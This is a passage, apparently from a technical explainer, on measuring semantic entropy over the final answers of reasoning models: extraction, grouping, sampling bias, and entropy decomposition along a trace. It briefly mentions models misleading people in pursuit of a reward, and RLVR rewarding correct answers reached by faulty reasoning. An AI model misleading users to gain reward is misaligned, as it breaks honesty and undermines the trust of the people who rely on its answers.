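# Semantic entropy over the final answers of chain-of-thought and reasoning models

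## What is semantic entropy, and what changes when a model reasons before it answers?

Semantic entropy is an estimate of how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, a user asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the replies spread over the groups. The entropy is zero if all the replies agree and high if they spread over many meanings, in which case there is reason to distrust any single reply. A group at the University of Oxford introduced the method in 2023 for answers of a few words or a sentence. Models that write long stretches of reasoning before they answer have since become common, and researchers now apply the method to their final answers. Whether the entropy still measures the same uncertainty in these models depends on what makes their final answers agree or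 differ.

### The calculation

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly draws one according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, these become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the more likely token is drawn almost every time.

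The obvious measure of uncertainty would be the Shannon entropy of the model's distribution over texts, which is zero when one text has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The trouble is that one answer has many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced the method, use the capital of France to make the point. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94, exactly what it would be if the second answer had been "Rome". Merge the two ways of saying Paris and it drops to 0.33. (Token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over one response, has the same weakness, since it also mixes doubt about wording with doubt about content.)

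The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question from one model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Entailment in one direction is not enough: "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment can do the checking, or a general-purpose language model can.
3. Compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over the groups c and p(c) is the probability of a group.

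There are two ways to calculate p(c). The likelihood-weighted form adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts in a group, then divides by the total over all groups. The counting form, usually called "discrete" semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in the group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed the counting form because GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, and they found that it performed about as well. The counting form also avoids the need to choose whether to adjust for text length. The probability of a text shrinks exponentially with its length, so the likelihood-weighted form usually uses an average per token, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that this has little theoretical justification.

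Here is the counting form on a word problem. A model answers ten times; seven answers are 12, two are 18 and one is 15. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, about 2.30. Some researchers divide by that maximum so that results from different sample sizes share one scale. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does this, and on its scale the example scores 0.35.

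*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the counting form at various sample sizes with a likelihood-weighted estimate from 100 samples. At ten samples the counting form was too low on average, because rare answers tend not to appear. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a small catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their correction. Its basic version uses the number of answers that appeared exactly once. In the word problem, only one of the ten samples (the 15) is such an answer, which raises the estimated number of distinct answers from 3 to about 3.3. So an entropy of 0.80 is probably a slight underestimate, and a measured entropy of zero does not prove that the model would always give the same answer.

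### What its authors tested, and what they claimed

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which provides a supporting paragraph. On TriviaQA, the largest model's ten samples contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The method relies on this difference. Entropy separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, since a lower temperature produced too little variety and a higher one too many bad answers. Semantic entropy therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so comparing two models sampled differently is risky.

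In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and to five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and SVAMP, a collection of elementary maths word problems. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and used to judge whether the model was right. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. The maths problems were also answered in this short form, so the study did not measure the spread of worked solutions.

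Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer text, using paragraph-length biographies written by GPT-4. Two samples of the next sentence in a biography might differ in meaning only because one covers the person's family and the other their career. To avoid this problem, they split each biography into separate factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled short answers to those questions. A worked maths solution is easier to handle because it normally ends in one short answer that software can extract and compare.

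The authors intend the method to catch only confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The authors exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, cases where it misleads in pursuit of a reward, and "systematic failures of reasoning or generalization". The formula can't detect consistent errors, because ten copies of the same wrong answer have an entropy of zero, the same as ten copies of the right one.

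That exclusion did little harm on short factual questions, where Farquhar and colleagues inferred from their results that confabulations made up a large part of the errors. The proportion may be different when a model works through a hard physics problem, because it could easily make the same plausible mistake in every attempt.

### Ranking answers is not the same as calibration

Most studies in this area evaluate an uncertainty measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the measure gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, though some papers multiply the values by 100.

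Suppose a model gets two questions right, with entropies of 0 and 0.80, and two wrong, with entropies of 0.33 and 1.03. Of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.33 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A tie, such as when a wrong answer and a right one both have zero entropy, counts as half a success.

By this measure, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA in the 2023 experiments. In 2024 it averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. These figures come from models far weaker than current ones, answering in a sentence or less, so they are little help in predicting results for a model that reasons at length.

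Calibration is different from what AUROC measures, and a confidence score can do well on either one without the other. A score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. If it instead gave every right answer 90% and every wrong answer 80%, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be very poorly calibrated because all the answers given with 80% confidence would be wrong.

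Semantic entropy is measured in nats and is not a probability of being right, so calibration does not apply to it until it is converted into a probability. Another reason Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC is that a calibration score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text. Papers do not always distinguish calibration from AUROC. For example, *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes AUROC values as "calibration quality".

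### Chain of thought and reasoning models

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) originally defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" that the model writes before its answer. They found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write these steps, and that writing them considerably improved the models' performance on arithmetic and commonsense problems.

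When a model reasons before it answers, sampling several responses can also help choose the final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. When the model always took its most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses per problem and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

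Wang and colleagues named the practice self-consistency, a term that now also refers to the share of samples that match the most common answer. In the word problem above, that share is 0.7. They noticed that the share correlated with accuracy and suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate, a year before semantic entropy appeared.

The two numbers are close relatives. Both start from the probability that the model reaches a given answer by any route, which is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead there:

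P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning, answer | question).

Sampling complete responses and discarding the reasoning is a practical way to estimate that sum. Answer entropy is semantic entropy computed on the final answers alone. Unlike self-consistency, which is the majority answer's share of the samples, it takes the minority answers into account. If seven of ten samples agree, self-consistency is 0.7, but answer entropy is 0.61 when the other three share one answer and 0.94 when they all differ. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses answer entropy to decide which of a model's own majority answers are safe enough to train on.

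In Wei's and Wang's experiments the reasoning came from the prompt. A reasoning model has learned to do it in training, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced that name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. RLVR puts an automatic check in its place. The reward v is a fixed positive number if the response's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and training maximises the average of

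v(question, response) − β · KL,

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the price of drifting. For grade-school maths, the check takes the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. Nothing in v depends on the reasoning, so a response with faulty steps and the right number earns full marks. Nor does v reward a model for spreading its answers when it is unsure.

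The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero with no human-written solutions to imitate. Training rewarded it for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts. During training its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work, backtrack and try other approaches within a single response. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several samples raised that to 86.7%. A vote can only help if the samples disagree, so at least on these problems there was still some variation in the final answers to measure. Guo and colleagues also trained smaller models on the larger model's outputs, and these are reasoning models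 too.

### Why older findings may not carry over

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons not to assume that everything researchers had learned about sampling from ordinary models also holds for reasoning models. The paper studies self-consistency and verbalized confidence (a number the model states along with its answer), but the reasons apply equally to answer entropy.

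A single reasoning trace, the full reasoning text of one response, already explores alternatives. An ordinary model that is unsure whether the answer is 12 or 18 gives 12 on some runs and 18 on others. A reasoning model may consider both in the same trace, discard 18 and answer 12 every time. Some of the uncertainty that used to appear as differences between samples would then appear within each trace, and it is unclear how much another sample would add. Another sample would certainly take more compute, since Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response, while models in the *Nature* experiments were asked for one sentence.

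Verbalized confidence also changes, because a reasoning model states it after writing a long chain of thought. Podolak and Verma describe sampling many answers and writing one long chain of thought as two ways of exploring the same distribution of possible answers, and they argue that verbalized confidence is trustworthy only after such exploration. If they are right, verbalized confidence and agreement between samples could carry much the same information in a reasoning model, even where they complemented each other in an ordinary one, but the argument alone does not rule out that they combine in some new way.

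The remaining reason is that RLVR has concentrated on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so uncertainty signals may behave differently there than in law or biology. That concentration is only partial. *Tulu 3* already included instruction-following tasks that a program can check, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names coding alongside maths as a natural fit, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes extensions to medical reasoning that reward agreement with reference answers or scoring rubrics. The difference between maths and other subjects may therefore be smaller for newer models than for the three mid-sized open models that Del and colleagues tested.

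## How are final answers extracted, grouped and turned into an entropy?

A reasoning model's response can run to tens of thousands of tokens, only a few of which are the answer. To compute answer entropy, software has to find the answer in each response, group the answers that match, and count the answers in each group. A mistake in any of these steps can change the entropy in a way that looks like a change in the model's uncertainty.

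### Finding the answer

The software first discards the reasoning, because it often contains several candidate answers that the model went on to reject. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models mark where the answer begins, so the software can usually remove everything before that point.

What remains may still be a paragraph. In maths, researchers usually prompt the model to put its final answer in a box (a formatting command that draws a frame around an expression), and software reads the contents. If there is no box, the software can search for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number. Taking the last number can easily fail. From "The stops are 25 miles apart on a trip of 60 miles", it extracts 60 instead of 25. Using a second language model is more flexible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) prompts a strong model to reduce each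 response to a short standard answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers behind RLVR, cites a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The software then normalises the answer by removing spaces, currency signs, units and formatting commands. It has to remove enough that different ways of writing the same answer match, but not so much that different answers match too, as when dropping the units turns both "3 hours" and "3 minutes" into 3.

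### Testing whether two answers match

Multiple choice is the easiest case, since the software only has to compare letters. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) groups answers this way. But models sometimes write out the text of an option instead of its letter, as *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes, and a study that shuffles the options between samples has to match each letter to its original option before counting.

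Plain numbers are nearly as easy, since the software compares their values, perhaps with a small tolerance for rounding. Formulas need computer algebra, which can tell that x(x + 1) and x² + x are the same by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero. Developers often combine these tests, starting with the one that needs the least computation. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure used for the open reasoning model Skywork-OR1. The software takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with a program called Math-Verify, and compares the resulting text with the answer key. It runs Math-Verify's full comparison only if the texts differ. According to the report, this can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

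Free-text answers can be grouped by an entailment model or by a general language model acting as a judge. McCabe and colleagues compared both with one person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's short answers to 131 questions. Where the answers had more than one meaning, the entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs and the language model on 84%. Where the person thought all the answers meant the same, the entailment model agreed on 89% of pairs and separated the other 11%.

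An entailment model is a poor choice for maths. It is trained on pairs of sentences, where similar wording usually means similar meaning. But "The distance is 25 miles" and "The distance is 40 miles" differ by only one number and contradict each other. 448/15625 and 0.028672 look completely different, and recognising that they are equal requires division.

There is little direct evidence on this. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the entailment model with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means) and grouped answers whose embeddings were close. This method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and three of the five exceptions were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. That would be expected if closeness in meaning is a bad guide to whether numbers are equal, but the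 entailment method was not the best in all three, and the study did not check how the numbers were grouped.

Unlike exact matching, tolerances and judges can also make the groups, and therefore the entropy, depend on the order in which the software compares answers. For example, if numbers within 1% of each other count as equal, then 100 matches 101 and 101 matches 102, but 100 does not match 102.

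### What a mistake does to the entropy

In the word problem from the previous section, ten samples gave seven 12s, two 18s and one 15, for an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the seven 12s were written as "12" four times, "12.0" twice and "$12" once, software that does not normalise them would count three different answers. The shares would then be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy would rise to 1.47 nats even though the model's answers had not changed. The majority share would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

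Splitting a group raises the entropy by the group's share of the answers multiplied by the entropy of the split, here 0.7 × 0.96 ≈ 0.67. Formatting differences therefore add the most error when the model's answers agree most. If all ten answers are one half, but the model writes five as 1/2 and five as 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the same as if it had given two different answers five times each.

Merging different answers lowers the entropy. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems. If five samples said 20,736 and five said 20,735, this checker would put them all in one group, and the entropy would be 0 instead of 0.69. This is the worse kind of mistake for anyone who uses entropy to decide which answers to double-check, because they would check an answer with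 zero entropy last.

### How often the software is wrong

Most of the measurements come from research on the checkers used in RLVR. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths training sets. They treated GPT-4o's judgements as correct, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched human judgements. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. This dropped to 78% on the hardest set, and one checker accepted just 47% of the right answers to general science questions. The checkers also rejected a larger share of right answers from more capable models, because these models solve harder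 problems, whose answers are more complicated to write down.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a judge on 500 problems from MATH. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers (including 0.028672, because the key had 448/15625) and wrongly accepted none. The judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. A judge seems to work better as a second check. When Huang and colleagues used one only for answers that the rules had rejected, the combination recognised about 3 percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. The same order would make sense for grouping, with rules merging what they can before a model checks the groups that are left.

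Outside maths the gap between the two approaches is much larger. *General-Reasoner* tested both on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. Gemini's errors may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Gupta and Joshi summarise a separate audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. According to *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025), the most common reasons for these false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

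*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) comes closest to testing grouping, using pairs of expressions that are certain to be mathematically identical. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Checkers accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers, depending on the configuration. For one checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on input it was supposed to handle. So naming the library is not enough, and two papers that report entropies for the same model may have measured different things.

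These rates don't translate directly into errors in answer entropy, because grouping compares samples with each other and not with an answer key. If a model writes 0.028672 in all ten samples, even a crude text comparison will correctly put them in one group. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that failures tend to occur together in several samples of the same question, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight samples, though some of that correlation may reflect how hard the questions are. In such cases the error is in the grading, where the study records a correct answer as wrong with zero entropy. This lowers the AUROC and makes confident errors look more common than they are.

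### Responses without an answer

Some responses never reach an answer because they hit the token limit, and others contain an answer that the software can't read. What a study does with them can change the entropy considerably. Suppose six of ten samples say 12, two say 18 and two run out of tokens:

- If the study discards the two unfinished responses, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56.
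- If it puts them in a "no answer" group, the entropy is 0.95.
- If it treats each as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.09.

Discarding unfinished samples is risky because they are probably not a random selection. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so the token limit mainly removes samples from the questions whose answers most warrant doubt. If eight of ten samples run out of tokens and the other two agree, discarding the eight gives an entropy of zero based on only two answers.

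A "no answer" group is also flawed, because if all ten samples run out of tokens, they form a single group and the entropy is again zero. The last-number rule is worse than either option because it counts a number from the middle of an unfinished calculation as an answer. The simplest safeguard is to report the number of missing answers next to the entropy. RLVR researchers face the same choice in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, leaving truncated responses out of the training signal helps when the token limit is short but not when it is long.

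### How many samples?

The last step is to count the answers in each group, because the likelihood-weighted form of semantic entropy does not suit long traces. If the average token has a probability of 0.9, a trace that is 100 tokens longer than another is about 38,000 times less likely, so the shortest traces would get almost all the weight. The usual per-token averaging avoids this, but the weights then mostly reflect how predictable the wording of the reasoning was. Counting has neither problem, but it depends heavily on the number of samples, K.

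The entropy of K samples can't exceed ln K, and multiple choice can lower that maximum further. Mudgal gives the range for five samples as 0 to 2.32 bits (1.61 nats). But with only four options, the most even split of five answers is 2-1-1-1, which has an entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). Mudgal's example, in which a model answered D, A, B, D, C, has this split, so its score is the highest possible even though it is below 2.32 bits. Dividing by ln K doesn't correct for this, since the normalised entropy of ten samples over four options can't exceed 0.59.

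A small K also allows few distinct scores, which produces many ties, and it misses rare answers. The table shows both effects. Its last two columns assume a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, for a true entropy of 0.33.

| Samples (K) | Highest possible entropy | Distinct values | Chance that all samples agree | Average measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 82% | 0.12 |
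| 5 | 1.61 | 7 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 21 | 43% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 39 | 35% | 0.27 |

Even with ten samples, this model looks perfectly certain about a third of the time.

Statisticians have developed many corrections for this bias over decades. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared eight estimators on simulated samples of ten. Where there were more than ten possible answers, plain counting was typically off by 0.8 to 1.4 nats, and their own method by 0.5 to 0.6. With ten or fewer possible answers, the improvement was much smaller. They then used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. Several corrected estimators beat plain counting, but their overall AUROCs were within 0.00055 of one another. They suggest this is partly because detecting errors only requires ranking questions correctly, which a biased estimate can often do.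 Their correction also changes nothing when all the samples agree, which is a serious limitation for a reasoning model that gives the same answer every time to much of a benchmark. The earlier study by McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of the number of distinct meanings were better than entropy at flagging wrong answers.

A Bayesian estimate does distinguish two matching samples from ten. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a prior belief about how a model's answers are distributed and update it with each sample. In the basic version, if there are M possible answers, answer j appears c_j times in K samples, and α is the weight of the prior, the expected entropy is

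E[H] = ψ(K + Mα + 1) − Σ [(c_j + α) / (K + Mα)] · ψ(c_j + α + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With two possible answers and α = 1, two matching samples give an estimate of 0.46 nats and ten matching samples give 0.25. Plain counting gives zero for both. In practice M is unknown, so the method averages over plausible values, which it learns from a small training set. It can also keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so that hard questions get more samples. It needed only 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC.

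The whole saving probably wouldn't carry over to reasoning models. The full method also uses the probability of each sampled text as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning, a step Ciosek and colleagues call "key to obtaining good empirical results". For a short answer such as "Paris", the bound is informative. But a trace of 10,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, which is too small to be a useful bound. The basic version and the adaptive sampling would still work.

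No estimator is unbiased for every distribution if K is fixed in advance, but one exists if sampling can continue for as long as necessary. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, draw one sample and then keep drawing until the same answer comes up again. If that takes N more draws, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or zero if the answer repeats immediately. A single estimate is very noisy, and if the model gives the first answer only 1% of the time, it will take about 100 more traces to see it again.

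### Temperature

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, define a model's response distribution for a particular set of sampling settings, including the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. By that definition, a model's answer entropy depends on those settings. McCabe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Mudgal used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, and both choices tend to reduce variety.

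For a one-token answer, the probabilities at one temperature are enough to calculate the entropy at another. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22. No such formula exists for a reasoned answer, because the temperature affects every token of the reasoning and many traces can lead to the same answer. Finding the entropy at another temperature requires sampling again.

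Researchers must also choose which answer to grade. McCabe and colleagues followed the *Nature* study in grading a separate low-temperature answer. With a reasoning model, this requires generating another full trace, and its answer may not match any of the groups. Grading the majority answer avoids both problems, but the AUROC then measures how well entropy predicts errors in the majority vote rather than in a single response.

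### Entropy or majority share?

Once the answers are grouped, the majority share is as easy to compute as the entropy. With two samples, both measures rank questions identically because the answers either match or don't. With four or five, entropy separates some splits that have the same majority share, such as 3-2 and 3-1-1. With six or more, the two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. For example, a 4-1-1 split has a larger majority share than a 3-3 split but also a higher entropy (0.87 against 0.69). With eight samples, the same is true of a 5-1-1-1 split compared with a 4-4 split (1.07 against 0.69).

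In these cases, the majority answer's share of the samples seems to be a better predictor than entropy of whether that answer is right. In a 4-4 split, at least half the samples are wrong, and the choice between the two answers is arbitrary. In a 5-1-1-1 split, one answer is clearly ahead and the others look like isolated errors, yet entropy is higher because there are more distinct answers. With ten samples, a 6-2-1-1 split and a 4-3-3 split have exactly the same entropy (1.09), although the leading answer has 60% of the samples in the first and 40% in the second.

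The majority share is also less sensitive to some extraction errors. If the software reads the two 18s in the word problem as "18" and "18.0", the entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.94 while the share stays at 0.7. But a single frequent competing answer may well be more worrying than three unrelated mistakes. The share is the same in both cases, and the entropy is lower for the single competing answer.

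## Where does the uncertainty go when a chain of thought comes first?

When a model answers directly, its uncertainty shows in the probabilities of the answer tokens. For example, 12 and 18 may both have a substantial probability as the next token. When a model reasons first, one answer usually has most of the probability by the time the model writes it, because the trace has already led to that answer. The uncertainty lies earlier, in the random token choices that lead one trace to 12 and another to 18.

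### Splitting answer entropy in two

Write Q for the question, R for the trace and A for the final answer. For any single response,

−log p(A | Q) = log [p(A | R, Q) / p(A | Q)] − log p(A | R, Q),

because the two copies of p(A | R, Q) cancel. Taking the average over all the responses the model could give turns the left side into answer entropy, and the right side into two standard quantities from information theory:

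H(A | Q) = I(A; R | Q) + H(A | R, Q).

I(A; R | Q), the trace term, is the mutual information between the trace and the answer. It measures how much the answer depends on which trace the model sampled. H(A | R, Q), the leftover term, is the average uncertainty about the answer once the trace is complete.

Suppose a model reads an ambiguous word problem one way in half of its traces and answers 12, and reads it another way in the other half and answers 18. The answer looks certain given any single trace, so the leftover term is zero, but the answer entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The table compares this model with two others that also give each answer half the time.

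| Model | Answer entropy | Trace term | Leftover term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, with 12 and 18 equally likely | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reasons first, and every trace settles the answer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reasons first, but each trace leaves a 5% chance of the other answer | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Sampling complete responses and counting the answers gives only the total, so it can't distinguish these models. Separating the two terms requires holding a trace fixed and sampling several answers from it.

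A large trace term doesn't mean the reasoning is good, because a trace that leads firmly to a wrong answer contributes as much as one that leads equally firmly to the right answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses a similar formula to measure how useful a trace is, but with the correct answer in place of the model's own.

The trace term also can't exceed the entropy of the trace. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, prove a finer version of this limit that treats connecting words such as "wait" and "thus" separately from the substance of the reasoning. Their bound on answer entropy includes a leftover term, which is zero exactly when the substance of the trace determines the answer. In practice such limits are probably very loose, since much of the variation between long traces is in wording that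 doesn't affect the answer.

### How much doubt is left at the end of a trace?

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring the leftover term directly. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written for US maths competition problems, cut them at several points, and added a sentence telling the model to conclude. They then sampled eight answers from each cut. Entropy fell similarly along the trace at every level of difficulty, and by the end it was low whether the final answer was right or wrong. Most of the answer entropy in these models must therefore come from differences between traces.

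This is a problem for any confidence measure that uses only the probability of the answer tokens. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning, when the correct answer is 2. As the trace converges on 3, the model's probability for that answer rises above its level without reasoning. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. The trace implies the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability mostly shows that the answer agrees with the trace.

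Two of the tested measures closely match the decomposition. The first averages −log p of each answer given its own trace over ten sampled responses, which estimates the leftover term. The second is the majority answer's share of the ten, which drops when different traces reach different answers. If half the traces lead to 12 and half lead to 18, the first measure is close to zero and the second is 0.5, so only the second reflects the uncertainty.

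Welch and colleagues compared the measures on four sets of image questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with and without a prompt to reason. Reasoning made the probability-based measures worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where it improved accuracy. The majority share remained reliable on all four sets. A version of the model trained to reason showed the same pattern more strongly. They didn't test semantic entropy, but answer entropy should also remain reliable because, like the majority share, it uses the spread of answers over complete responses. In text models, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise describes the distribution at the answer token as heavily saturated once the model has reasoned.

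The answer is often settled well before the trace ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4) maths, logic and science questions, then cut the traces after every sentence and forced an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), the largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

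To check that the later text mattered less, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. Changing 20% of the numbers after the jump left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changes came before it. They kept only traces in which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence, so the study is good evidence about where in a trace the doubt disappears, but not about how often it does.

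If this pattern is general, much of the compute used to measure answer entropy goes to generating text that no longer affects the answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to detect the jump, and stopping there shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Sampling only that far should give nearly the same answer entropy with less compute, although they didn't test this.

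They also found that separate traces of one problem tend to contain the same candidate answers. Among the confident intermediate guesses that gpt-oss-20b later dropped on MATH-500, a typical pair of traces had 71% in common. So if one trace reaches 18 before ending at 12, the others may well do the same. If they all end at 12, answer entropy doesn't reflect the earlier candidate.

### Why reasoning upsets calibration

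The majority share, unlike entropy, can be read as a probability, so researchers can check whether it is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues did this on a large scale. They found base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, are well calibrated when they answer directly but much less so when they reason through maths problems before answering.

Their definition starts with a "collapsing function", which groups responses that give the same answer into one class. A model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most likely class. The majority share estimates this probability. The model is calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often the most likely class is right.

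Next-token training doesn't use classes of answers, so it isn't obvious why any model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by showing that adjusting a miscalibrated model's probabilities can reduce its loss (the penalty that training minimises). Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every response in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling would bring the confidence down to 60% and reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would reduce its loss. They assume that training will find any such correction that is easy to learn.

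Whether a correction is easy depends on how the model writes. It produces one token at a time, so it has to make the correction through its next-token probabilities. The corrected probability of a token is proportional to

p(token) × [1 + (m − 1) · g],

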